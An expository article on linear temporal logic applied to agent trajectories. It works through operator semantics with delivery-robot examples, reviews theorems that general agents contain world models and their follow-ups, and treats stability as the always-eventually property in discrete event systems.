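# Linear temporal operators on agent trajectories: always-eventually stability and response properties

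## How temporal operators are evaluated on a trajectory

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing the order of events along a single, unending sequence. It adds four operators to the connectives of ordinary logic ("not", "and", "or", "if … then"): next (○), until (U), eventually (◇) and always (□). An LTL formula can be true at one point in the sequence and false at the following one. Engineers use LTL to specify requirements for hardware, software and robots, and to check automatically whether a design meets them. Artificial intelligence researchers also use it to express agents' goals, because a goal like "keep coming back to the charging station" concerns a whole course of behaviour.

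Under the truth clauses for □ and ◇, □◇φ requires φ to hold again and again along a trajectory, while □(p → ◇q) requires q to hold at the same step as each occurrence of p or later. The second formula requires q only when p occurs, so a trajectory on which p never occurs satisfies it even if q never occurs.

Temporal logic began in philosophy. In the 1950s, the New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior developed "tense logic", with operators for "it will be the case that" and "it was the case that". He hoped to clear up old puzzles about determinism, divine foreknowledge and human freedom, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999). Hans Kamp added "since" and "until" in his 1968 doctoral dissertation. Prior had remarked in 1967 that a logic of discrete moments would suit "the working of a digital computer", but Astarte's *Tense & temporality* recounts that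 computer scientists came to the subject differently, through work that led from Zohar Manna's proofs that programs terminate to the work of Amir Pnueli.

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, wanted to reason about programs that are not supposed to finish. Proof methods of the time assumed that a program takes an input, computes and stops, but an operating system that stops has usually failed. Whether it is correct depends on what it keeps doing, such as responding to every request. Pnueli adapted a tense logic that Rescher and Urquhart had studied and applied it to sequences of program states. Lamport (2010), in *Temporal Logic*, recalls that it sounded to him like another useless formalism, but that attending a Stanford seminar on it was one of the best decisions he ever made.

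### Trajectories, propositions and suffixes

At each step an agent finds its environment in some state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, call the resulting sequence a trajectory, τ = (s0, a0, s1, a1, …). Position i of the trajectory holds the pair (sᵢ, aᵢ). The sequence never ends. This is an idealisation, but a useful one, since "again and again" has no clear meaning on a record that simply breaks off. (Finite records, such as the log of a tool-using agent, need amended rules.)

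An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each position. Formally, it is a set of state-action pairs, and it is true at position i exactly when (sᵢ, aᵢ) belongs to the set. For example, "the robot is at home" is the set of all pairs whose state places the robot at home, and "the robot delivers" is the set of all pairs whose action is "deliver". *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) uses whole transitions (s, a, s′) instead, so that a basic statement can also mention where the action led. The choice makes little difference, because ○ can express that the pair (s, a) occurs at position i and the state s′ comes next, which is exactly when the transition (s, a, s′) occurs at i.

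The propositions chosen for a specification limit what its formulas can constrain. Two trajectories on which the same propositions hold at the same positions satisfy the same formulas, so if no proposition is about the battery, no formula can constrain it.

The suffix τ[i] = (sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁, …) is the part of the trajectory from position i onward. Every suffix of an infinite trajectory is also an infinite trajectory, so the same rules apply at every position. A formula φ holds at position i when τ[i] satisfies it, written τ[i] ⊨ φ, and the whole trajectory satisfies φ when τ[0] does. Standard LTL has no operators for the past, so what happened before position i does not affect whether φ holds there.

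### The truth clauses

The rules start from atomic propositions and work outward through a formula.

- τ[i] ⊨ p, for an atomic proposition p, when (sᵢ, aᵢ) belongs to p.
- τ[i] ⊨ ¬φ when τ[i] does not satisfy φ, and τ[i] ⊨ φ ∧ ψ when τ[i] satisfies both φ and ψ. The connectives ∨ and → follow in the usual way; in particular, φ → ψ is true wherever φ is false.
- τ[i] ⊨ ○φ when τ[i+1] ⊨ φ.
- τ[i] ⊨ φ U ψ when there is some k ≥ i such that τ[k] ⊨ ψ, and τ[j] ⊨ φ for every j with i ≤ j < k.

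The formula φ U ψ is true at position i if ψ holds at some position k ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including k. From k onward, φ may hold or fail. If ψ already holds at i, then φ U ψ is true there regardless of φ, because we can take k = i, which leaves no positions where φ must hold.

The other two operators are abbreviations, so they need no clauses of their own. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, is short for true U φ. Since the left-hand side is true everywhere, the clause requires only that φ hold at some k ≥ i. "Always φ" is short for ¬◇¬φ, which means that φ fails at no position from i onward and therefore holds at every k ≥ i.

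Since k may equal i, "eventually" includes the present position. A robot that is delivering now satisfies ◇g (with g for "delivers") even if it never delivers again. In ordinary English, "eventually" usually suggests a later time. Prior's "it will be the case" likewise covers only strictly later moments, as does the version of until that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for Kamp. Pnueli's 1977 definition includes the present, and computer science has mostly kept that convention. One small drawback is that ○ has to be a separate operator. With a strict until, "false until φ" means that φ holds at the very next position, because no position in between could make "false" true. The same formula just means φ if until includes the present.

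The truth clause defines the strong until, but the English word "until" often means something weaker. Someone told "Stay at home until a request arrives" has done as asked if no request ever comes and they stay at home forever. The weak until, W, covers this reading and is defined by φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ □φ. Conversely, φ U ψ is equivalent to (φ W ψ) ∧ ◇ψ, so the strong until adds the requirement that ψ eventually holds. The choice can matter a good deal in a specification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule that whenever a program sends a message, it does not mark the message "sent" until an acknowledgement comes back. If a message is lost in the network, the program breaks the rule under the strong until, but complies under the weak until as long as it never marks that message "sent".

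Until also obeys an unfolding law:

φ U ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ○(φ U ψ))

The formula φ U ψ holds now if either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next position. This expansion law reduces a claim about the entire future to one about the present position and the next, which makes evaluation by hand or by machine practical. Eventually and always unfold in the same way, as ◇φ = φ ∨ ○◇φ and □φ = φ ∧ ○□φ.

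The law alone does not fully determine the meaning of until. On a trajectory where h holds at every position and r at none, the law for h U r reduces to "true now if and only if true next", which fits both "true everywhere" and "true nowhere". Under the truth clause, h U r is true nowhere, because r never occurs. The weak until satisfies the same equation but is true everywhere on this trajectory. Logicians therefore add a second axiom, which makes the strong until the least solution of the equation, meaning the one that is true at the fewest positions. Without this axiom, φ U ψ could count as true even if ψ were put off from each position to the next forever.

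### One trajectory worked through

Suppose a delivery robot repeats the same four steps forever. At position 0 it is at home (h). At position 1 it is on the road and a request arrives (r). At position 2 it drives, and none of the three propositions holds. At position 3 it takes the action "deliver" (g), and at position 4 it is home again. The sets of propositions that hold along the trajectory form the loop {h}, {r}, {}, {g}.

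The suffixes at positions 0 and 4 have the same propositions, so every formula has the same truth value at both positions, and the table needs only four columns to cover the infinite trajectory. Each formula's row is computed only from the rows of its subformulas.

| Formula | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Steps for position 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | T | F | F | F | the loop itself |
| r | F | T | F | F | the loop itself |
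| g | F | F | F | T | the loop itself |
| ○r | T | F | F | F | r holds at position 1 |
| h U r | T | T | F | F | r holds at k = 1, and h holds at 0, the only position before it |
| ◇g | T | T | T | T | g holds at k = 3 |
| □h | F | F | F | F | h fails at position 1 |
| ◇h | T | T | T | T | h holds at k = 0, the present position |
| □◇h | T | T | T | T | the row for ◇h has no F |
| ◇□h | F | F | F | F | the row for □h has no T |
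| r → ◇g | T | T | T | T | r is false at 0, so the implication holds |
| □(r → ◇g) | T | T | T | T | the row for r → ◇g has no F; position 1, where r holds, has a delivery at 3 |

The row for h U r shows how the unfolding law applies. At position 0, r fails and h holds, so h U r has the same value there as at position 1, where it is true because r holds. At position 2, neither r nor h holds, so h U r is false there regardless of what follows, even though another request occurs three steps later.

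The order of □ and ◇ changes what a formula means. The formula □◇h is true if, at every position, the robot is at home or will return later, which means it is home infinitely often. This holds on the loop, where the robot is never more than three steps from home. The formula ◇□h is true if, from some position on, the robot stays home forever. This fails on the loop because h is false at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and so on.

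The box in front of r → ◇g requires the implication to hold at every position. Without it, the implication would only have to hold at position 0, where no request has arrived, so the formula would be true even for a robot that ignored every later request.

Murray, Wongpiromsarn and Topcu (2012), in *Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)*, list two equations that fail, and the loop is a counterexample to both. The first equates ◇(h ∧ g) with ◇h ∧ ◇g. On the loop, ◇h ∧ ◇g is true because the robot is at home at some point and delivers at some point, but ◇(h ∧ g) is false because it never does both at once. The second equates □(h ∨ ¬h) with □h ∨ □¬h. Here □(h ∨ ¬h) is true because the robot is either at home or away at every moment, but □h ∨ □¬h is false because it is neither always at home nor always away.

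A pure loop is misleading in one respect, because every position recurs. A formula that begins with ◇ or □ therefore has the same value in all four columns, and ◇h always has the same value as □◇h. If the robot starts at home, leaves and never returns, ◇h is true at position 0 and □◇h is false. *Linear Temporal Logic* (Tinelli, 2022) gives a longer table in which a proposition p is false at positions 8 and 9 and true everywhere else. In that table, □p is false up to and including position 9 and true from position 10 on, so ◇□p is true from the start.

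### From a trajectory to a policy

Every formula is either true or false on a single trajectory. But an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, usually allows many trajectories, because the environment may respond in more than one way and the policy itself may involve chance. Tinelli distinguishes between a formula holding on some path of a system and holding on all of them. If "the system satisfies φ" means that φ holds on all its paths, a system may satisfy neither φ nor ¬φ. For example, a robot that reaches the customer on some trajectories but not on others satisfies neither ◇g nor ¬◇g.

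In a probabilistic environment, we can also measure the probability that a policy satisfies a formula. Suppose the robot is waiting with a parcel and a cold motor. At each step the motor starts with probability 1/2, and once it runs the robot delivers. The probability that the motor is still cold after n steps is (1/2)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. A trajectory on which the motor never starts is possible, and ◇g is false on it, but its probability is 0. So the policy satisfies ◇g with probability 1, though not on every trajectory.

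Now suppose the motor can also break for good. At each step, a cold, intact motor starts with probability 5/10, breaks with probability 1/10 and stays cold but intact with probability 4/10. Let x be the probability of ◇g from a position where the motor is cold and intact. By the unfolding law, ◇g holds if the motor starts at this step, or if it stays cold but intact and ◇g holds from the next position. This gives x = 5/10 + (4/10)x, and hence x = 5/6. If the robot can only wait for the motor, it cannot raise this probability.

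Always-formulas, by contrast, become harder to satisfy as the trajectory gets longer. If a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision at each step, independently of the other steps, it has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. Over an infinite trajectory, the probability that it never collides is 0, even though the risk at each step is small.

Both papers on agents rank policies by their probability of satisfying the formula. Subramani and colleagues give a trajectory the value 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not, then score a policy by its expected value, which equals the probability of satisfaction. Richens and colleagues define an optimal agent as one whose policy maximizes that probability. They let the policy depend on the whole history, whereas Subramani and colleagues consider only policies that depend on the current state. This kind of scoring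 does not measure how badly a trajectory violates the formula. For □h, a robot that leaves home once for a minute gets the same 0 as one that never comes home.

### Safety and guarantee properties

Nobody ever observes an infinite trajectory, so it is worth asking which formulas a finite beginning can settle.

A safety property is one whose every violation can be detected from a finite beginning of the trajectory. For example, "the robot never enters the stairwell" is a safety property, written □¬e, where e means "the robot is in the stairwell". Once the robot is in the stairwell, the formula is violated however the trajectory continues. No finite beginning can establish that the formula is satisfied, because the robot may still enter the stairwell later. "Safety" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that the property is desirable, so "the robot never delivers anything" is also a safety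 property.

When a trajectory satisfies a guarantee property, some finite prefix is enough to show it. For example, ◇g is satisfied at the first delivery, whatever the robot does afterwards. No finite prefix can show that ◇g is violated, since a robot that has not delivered yet may still do so. The negation of a safety property is always a guarantee property, and vice versa. Of the two versions of until, h U r is a guarantee property, because the arrival of r after an unbroken stretch of h proves it. The other version, h W r, is a safety property, because it can only fail at a definite position, the first one at which neither h nor r holds while r has not yet occurred.

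Pnueli's examples already reflect the distinction between safety and guarantee properties. A program is "partially correct" if its result is right whenever it reaches its exit, and "totally correct" if it also reaches the exit. A program that runs forever without an answer is therefore partially correct. Partial correctness is a safety property. For a given input, total correctness adds the guarantee property that the program reaches its exit.

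It also determines whether "on every trajectory" and "with probability 1" are equivalent for a policy. They are equivalent for a safety property. If some possible trajectory violates □¬e, a finite beginning of it already contains the violation. That beginning has probability greater than 0, so the policy satisfies □¬e with probability below 1. A guarantee property can hold with probability 1 and still fail on some possible trajectory, as with the robot whose motor might in principle stay cold forever.

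Many formulas belong to neither class, including □◇h and □(r → ◇g). After any finite number of steps, the delivery robot may still come home infinitely often, which satisfies □◇h, or never again, which violates it. Similarly, it may answer every outstanding request and receive no more, which satisfies □(r → ◇g), or receive another request and never answer it, which violates the formula. Observing the robot for longer does not help, because the same continuations remain possible at every later position.

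## Reaching states in order: the goals in "General agents contain world models"

The delivery robot's standing duties, □◇h and □(r → ◇g), never end, but many other goals can be completed, such as collecting a parcel, bringing it to the customer and going back to the charger. Richens and colleagues build their whole goal language from tasks of this kind and use it to ask whether an agent that is good at many of them must have learned how its environment works.

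Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether an agent needs a world model to behave intelligently. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. Other researchers build model-based agents, which learn to predict the consequences of their actions and plan with those predictions. Richens and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, anyone who can query an agent's policy can calculate from its choices how likely each action is to lead to each state. They call a set of such probabilities a world model.

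### Goals, sequences and alternatives

The simplest goal requires an atomic proposition v to hold now (v), at the next step (○v) or at some time from now on (◇v). A sequential goal is a list of these goals to be achieved in order, ⟨φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ⟩, and its depth is the number of sub-goals, n. A composite goal joins sequential goals with "or", and its depth is that of its longest sequence. For example, a robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then go to its charging station. This is a composite goal of depth 3 with two alternatives, one for each order of the rooms.

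The angle brackets abbreviate an LTL formula, which we can write out from the front:

- If the first sub-goal is v, the formula is v ∧ (the rest).
- If it is ○v, the formula is ○(v ∧ the rest).
- If it is ◇v, the formula is ¬v U (v ∧ the rest).

The until in the last rule deals with failed attempts. Suppose the robot must collect a parcel (c) and then deliver (g) at the very next step. The two-step sequence is

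⟨◇c, ○g⟩ = ¬c U (c ∧ ○g)

On one trajectory, the robot collects a parcel at position 1, does nothing useful at position 2, collects another parcel at position 3 and delivers at position 4. It neither collects nor delivers after that.

| Formula | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | F | T | F | T | F | F |
| ○g | F | F | F | T | F | F |
| c ∧ ○g | F | F | F | T | F | F |
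| ◇(c ∧ ○g) | T | T | T | T | F | F |
| ¬c U (c ∧ ○g) | F | F | T | T | F | F |

The sequential goal is false at position 0 because the robot collects a parcel at position 1 without delivering at the next step. Both c ∧ ○g and ¬c are false at position 1, so the until fails. The plain formula ◇(c ∧ ○g) is true at position 0, because under it the robot may fail any number of times before it succeeds. The proof below relies on counting failures, so it requires the stricter version. With two ◇ sub-goals, as in ⟨◇c, ◇g⟩, the until makes no difference, because a delivery that comes after any collection also comes after the first one.

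After a sub-goal succeeds, the formula evaluates the rest of the sequence from that same position, so a single collection satisfies ⟨◇c, ◇c⟩. Requiring two collections takes a ○ sub-goal between them. In Richens and colleagues' verbal explanation, the agent moves on to the next sub-goal one step later, but Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives a case-by-case definition that agrees with the formula.

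### The theorem

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P_ss′(a) that depends on nothing else and never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. *General agents contain world models* calls this property "communicating", while the conference slides by Richens, Abel and colleagues, *General agents need world models*, call it "irreducible". The agent fully observes the state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as one of its inputs.

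The agent doesn't have to be optimal. It has failure rate δ on goals up to depth n if, for every composite goal ψ of depth at most n,

P(the agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest probability any policy attains for ψ)

With δ = 0.1, if the best policy achieves a goal half the time, the agent has to achieve it at least 45% of the time.

For any such agent with n > 1, the policy determines an estimate P̂_ss′(a) of each transition probability, with

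|P̂_ss′(a) − P_ss′(a)| ≤ √( 2P_ss′(a)(1 − P_ss′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When δ is small and n is large, the error scales as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n).

In the main bound, deeper goals can compensate for a lower success rate, because n and δ affect the bound only through the product (n − 1)(1 − δ). An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best policy (δ = 0.9) gets the same bound as a perfect agent if its goals are about ten times as deep. The bound is less informative for rare transitions. If the true probability is 0.001 and a perfect agent handles goals up to depth 201, the bound is about 0.003, three times the true probability, so an estimate of zero would still fall within it.

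Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every next-step goal ○v and still give no information about any transition probability. Suppose that, in each state, all actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Then every action is optimal for every ○v goal, so the policy's choices are compatible with any transition probability between 0 and 1.

### How a first action reveals a probability

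The proof gives a procedure for querying the agent. For a chosen transition, p is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. A "try" consists of reaching s and taking a there, and it succeeds if the next state is s′. The goal language expresses each try as two sub-goals: ◇(in s, taking a), then ○(in s′) for a success or ○(not in s′) for a failure. Ten tries with a fixed order of successes and failures form one sequence of 20 sub-goals. The goal "at most 2 successes in 10 tries" joins with "or" the 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 sequences that have zero, one or two successes.

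The questioner then offers the agent a composite goal with two branches:

- take action a first, then get the transition at most k times in 10 tries;
- take a different action b first, then get it more than k times in 10 tries.

The opening action adds a sub-goal, so the depth is 21, or in general 2m + 1 for m tries. The agent's first action commits it to one branch, and if that action is neither a nor b, the agent fails both.

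Since the environment is communicating, some policy returns to s from anywhere with probability 1, because each attempt has a non-zero chance of success and the goal allows unlimited attempts. Once the agent takes a in s, it cannot influence the outcome. The need to return to s therefore doesn't affect the best chance of fulfilling either branch, which is a binomial probability, the same as for counting heads in ten tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

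With p = 0.3 the numbers are:

| k | At most k successes (first action a) | More than k successes (first action b) | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | b |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | b |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | a |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | a |

An optimal agent switches from b to a between k = 2 and k = 3. A questioner who doesn't know p can infer from this that the median number of successes is 3, and so estimate p as about 3/10. Any p between roughly 0.259 and 0.355 would produce the same switch, so a more precise estimate requires more tries.

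An imperfect agent with δ = 0.4 may choose a branch whose probability is at least 60% of the better branch's. At k = 2 the worse branch has probability 0.383, just over 60% of 0.617, so the agent may already choose *a*, and the questioner would then estimate p as 0.2. At k = 3 the worse branch falls below the 60% threshold, so the agent has to choose *a*. Richens and colleagues convert this tolerance into the error bound with a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean.

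The argument requires the agent to be competent only at these counting goals, one for each k, and not at every goal up to depth n. Having a "world model" here means only that the policy contains enough information for an outsider to compute the probabilities. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses this information to plan.

### The experiment

To try the procedure out, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most 5 possible outcomes. Their agents learned from random exploration lasting between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each of eleven lengths. The questioner used a simplified procedure that pits a run of successes against a run of failures, on goals with a maximum depth from 10 to 600. These are some of the mean errors in the recovered probabilities:

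| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Past a depth of about 50, using deeper goals barely reduces the error, but training the agent more does. Presumably the procedure has recovered the agent's world model by that depth, and the remaining error comes from inaccuracies in that model.

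All the agents failed completely on some goals (δ = 1), so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked. Richens and colleagues measured the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04, and the mean error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth. This is encouraging because a competent agent that fails completely at a few goals is far more realistic than one with the same guarantee on every goal.

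But these agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its exploration and computed its answers from those estimates. Although the questioner saw only the answers, the agents were already known to contain a model. So the experiment tests the recovery procedure, but provides little evidence about whether agents trained without an explicit model contain one. The argument that they do relies on the theorem.

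### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

The proof relies on the agent being deterministic, but in February 2026 Cifuentes showed that the conclusion also holds for agents that sometimes act randomly, provided δ is below 1/2. On the two-branch question, an agent that picks its first action by a fair coin toss and then plays perfectly succeeds with probability 1/2. With δ = 0.2, that is good enough only if the better branch has a probability of at most 0.625. In the example above, the agent must therefore favour a at k = 3, where the better branch has probability 0.650, but may lean either way at k = 2, where it has 0.617. At δ = 1/2 the coin toss is always good enough, so the agent's answers need not reveal anything.

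For m tries, Cifuentes's error bound is

√(2p(1 − p)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

This still shrinks as one over the square root of m, but L grows without limit as δ approaches 1/2. Randomness makes the recovered model less accurate but doesn't prevent its recovery.

Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent can see what state it is in. The same bound holds, even in an environment where every state looks identical. This is strange, as Cifuentes acknowledges, because an agent that can never tell where it is apparently has to know how its world works. Cifuentes attributes the result to the goals, which set no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make all its tries, with the same chance of success as an expert navigator. All the "reasoning" happens at the first step, when the agent has to work out which branch is more likely. Cifuentes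 describes the goals in the proof, apart from p itself, as "completely independent from the world".

This seems like a serious doubt about the word "general". An agent could answer every question correctly from a table of probabilities and still be unable to navigate efficiently. The proof would also not apply to an agent that navigates superbly but is hopeless at odd counting goals. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The wording of the goals also matters, because they refer to the true states, and an agent can therefore achieve one without knowing that it has. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in the world of identical-looking states could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

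Cifuentes's other result greatly simplifies the questions the theorem needs. For ten tries, each question in the original proof joins 1,024 sequences, one for every possible order of successes and failures, but two sequences are enough. The questioner can offer "take a, then succeed r times in a row" or "take b, then fail t times in a row", which the agent can achieve with probability at most pʳ and (1 − p)ᵗ. Suppose p = 0.3 and r = 1. At t = 3, the agent compares 0.3 with 0.7³ = 0.343 and prefers the failures. At t = 4, it compares 0.3 with 0.7⁴ = 0.240 and prefers the success. Those two answers place p between about 0.276 and 0.318, a narrower range than ten tries gave, and the deeper of the two questions has depth 9 instead of 21.

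For deterministic agents with δ below 1/2, the error from two-branch goals shrinks as log n/n. This is faster than the original bound's 1/√n for imperfect agents, but slightly slower than its 1/n for a perfect agent. Richens and colleagues had already used two-branch questions in their experiment, and described them as simpler but with weaker error bounds.

Another paper from February 2026, *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* by Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, relaxes the guarantee itself. It assumes an agent that is competent at most tasks of a given depth but may fail at some. It also considers only the actions the agent can reliably carry out in a given state, which it calls affordances. For example, picking up a block is an affordance for a robot arm when the block is next to it. The paper's theorem yields a partial world model that covers only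 these actions. If an agent has a more than 90% probability of performing optimally on a random task of depth 100, theP formula gives a probability of at most about 1.5% that the error on an afforded transition exceeds 0.15.

This result depends on the assumption that an agent's failures on different tasks are independent. The assumption is hard to believe in the cases that matter, because an agent that is wrong about one transition will probably get many of the questions about it wrong together.

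### Certifying one transition at a time

In June 2026, Lu, Wu and colleagues went further in *World Models in Pieces* and argued that real agents can't satisfy the original premise. They prove that if a deterministic policy depends only on the goal and the current state and is suboptimal, then for any δ below 1 it violates the bound on some sufficiently deep goal. This can happen because small shortfalls compound. An agent that achieves 99% of the best possible success rate on each leg of a task achieves only about 37% of the best possible rate over a hundred legs.

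One proposal is to certify an agent's knowledge transition by transition, using questions like the original ones but with the branches "exactly r successes" and "exactly r + 1 successes". With ten tries and a success probability p of 0.3, exactly 3 successes has probability 0.267, against 0.233 for exactly 2 and 0.200 for exactly 4. The agent therefore chooses 3 over 2 and 3 over 4. Exactly r + 1 successes is likelier than exactly r whenever p is greater than (r + 1)/11, so these two answers place p between 3/11 and 4/11. The estimate is the midpoint, about 0.318.

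For a certified transition with m tries and δ below 1/2, Lu and colleagues bound the error by

1/(2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + p(1 − p)δ/(1 − 2δ)

The new bound is tight when δ is small. At n = 100, the reported figure is 0.67%, against 5.31% for the older bound. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because n counts tries in the new algorithm and sub-goals in the older theorem. With a hundred tries for both, the older figure would be about 3.7%, still several times larger. But the new bound's second term doesn't shrink as the number of tries grows. With δ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, it leaves an error of about 0.03 however many tries the goal contains, while the older bound goes to zero.

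A more serious limitation is that the auditor needs a simulator, or enough recorded interaction to estimate p well, because the algorithm grants a certificate only if the true p lies in the interval implied by the agent's choices. The method can therefore confirm that an agent understands a step the auditor already understands, but it can't extract trustworthy knowledge about dynamics that nobody has measured. Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent. The auditor therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether a failing agent has a bad model or plans badly with a good one.

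In Lu and colleagues' tests on a random 20-state environment, errors on certified transitions fell as the goals got deeper, while errors on uncertified ones stayed high. Part of this difference comes from the filter itself, which rejects transitions where the agent's answers disagree with the truth. A second test, in a 625-state maze, is more informative because the filter had not selected for success at whole tasks. They put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by near-optimal routes, but it often got stuck in loops when told to write on the paper. This is some evidence that certificates predict where an agent's plans will work.

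### Goals without □

All of these papers work with finite chains of "now", ○ and ◇, joined by "or". A trajectory that achieves such a goal does so by some definite position, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. Every composite goal is therefore a guarantee property. Cifuentes uses this in a proof to replace a sum over infinite trajectories with a sum over finite beginnings.

The language has no □. It allows negation of atomic propositions, as in "the next state is not s′", but not of whole goals, so □ can't be defined from ◇. The language therefore can't express even "never enter the stairwell".

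A sequence of sub-goals can't express □◇h either. It can require the robot to come home any fixed number of times, with a ○ sub-goal after each visit, but it can't require the robot to keep coming home forever, because no finite beginning of a trajectory determines whether □◇h holds. A sequence can't express the response property □(r → ◇g) for the same reason.

The theorem thus concerns goals that an agent can complete. An agent could achieve whichever goal of depth 600 it was given with the highest possible probability, then shut down permanently. The theorem doesn't address what we could learn from an agent's competence at □◇ goals.

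## A system that keeps returning to good states: stability as always-eventually

The goals in Richens and colleagues' theorem all have an end, but someone who runs a factory or a network usually wants the system to keep returning to working order indefinitely, whatever goes wrong. In the late 1980s, control theorists formalized this requirement for "discrete event dynamic systems", whose state changes only when an event occurs, such as a machine failing or a message arriving.

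The standard definition of stability comes from *Stability and stabilizability of discrete event dynamic systems* (Özveren, Willsky and Antsaklis, 1991). *Maintainability* (Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland, 2000) restates it by calling a state x stable with respect to a set of states E if every trajectory from x reaches E in finitely many steps and visits E infinitely often afterwards. A system is stable if all its states are stable.

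Kumar, Garg and Marcus (2005), in *Language Stability and Stabilizability of Discrete Event Dynamical Systems*, describe a machine that can be idle, working, broken or on display. The operator decides when to start it and whether to repair or replace it when it breaks, but she cannot control whether a working machine stops normally or fails. A repaired machine goes on display, then becomes idle again if it is approved or broken again if it is rejected. The good states are "idle" and "working".

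If the operator replaces the machine after every failure, it is idle again one step later, and the system is stable. If she always repairs it, every repair could be rejected, so one possible trajectory alternates between "broken" and "on display" forever. That trajectory makes the system unstable, however unlikely it is. Kumar and colleagues consider this requirement too restrictive, since it rules out repairs in favour of expensive replacements. An operator who keeps count could instead replace the machine after three rejected repairs, which returns it to "idle" at most seven steps after each failure. But this policy needs memory, and the definition assumes that the operator's choice depends only on the current state.

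### From the definition to □◇E

Let E also stand for the atomic proposition "the state is in E". Then "reaches E in finitely many steps" is ◇E, and "visits E infinitely often" is □◇E. The second translation works because if E holds at only finitely many positions, ◇E is false right after the last one, and if E holds at infinitely many positions, there is always another one ahead, so ◇E is true everywhere. Since □◇E implies ◇E, the definition simplifies to "x is stable if every trajectory from x satisfies □◇E".

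Nakamura and colleagues also give a shorter version, in which a system is stable if every infinite trajectory that starts outside E reaches E in finitely many steps. This version refers to only one visit, but the two are equivalent. Suppose every trajectory from every state satisfies ◇E. Take any trajectory τ and any position i. The suffix τ[i] is itself a trajectory, starting from sᵢ, so it satisfies ◇E. Since this holds for every i, τ ⊨ □◇E.

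*Satisfaction of linear temporal logic specifications through recurrence tools for hybrid systems* (Bisoffi and Dimarogonas, 2020) uses the same step for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps. The step is convenient because an engineer only has to show that the system returns once from any state to prove that it keeps returning forever.

The proof needs ◇E to hold from every state, not only the initial one. A machine that starts idle, breaks and stays broken satisfies ◇E on every trajectory from "idle" because it is in E at position 0, but it violates □◇E. The proof also assumes that the system could have produced every suffix from a fresh start, which can fail if the policy has a memory. For example, a robot that visits home exactly once reaches home from any starting state but violates □◇h. Counting the memory as part of the state fixes this. "Away, with the one visit already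 made" is then a state from which the robot never gets home, so the premise that it reaches home from every state is false.

### Four formulas compared

The formulas ◇E, □◇E, ◇□E and □E form a chain, each strictly stronger than the one before. In this table, + marks a position in E and − a position outside it.

| Trajectory | ◇E | □◇E | ◇□E | □E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| − − − − − … | F | F | F | F |
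| + − − − − … | T | F | F | F |
| + − + − + … | T | T | F | F |
| − + + + + … | T | T | T | F |
| + + + + + … | T | T | T | T |

◇□E implies □◇E. If E holds at every position from k onward, then every position i has a good position at or after it, namely the later of i and k. The negation of □◇E is ◇□¬E, so a trajectory violates stability exactly when it stays outside the good states from some position onward.

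Of the four formulas, □◇E is the strongest that the operator can guarantee while still using the machine. A working machine may fail at any time, so neither □E nor ◇□E holds on every trajectory. She could guarantee ◇□E only by never starting the machine again after some point.

### Three meanings of "stability"

"Stability" also names other properties. In their lecture on LTL, Murray and colleagues call ◇□p "stability" and □◇p "progress", and later use "stability" for a predicate that stays false. Definitions also differ in the theory of discrete event systems. Kumar and colleagues cite one group of papers in which a stable system reaches the legal states and stays there, and another in which it only has to visit them infinitely often.

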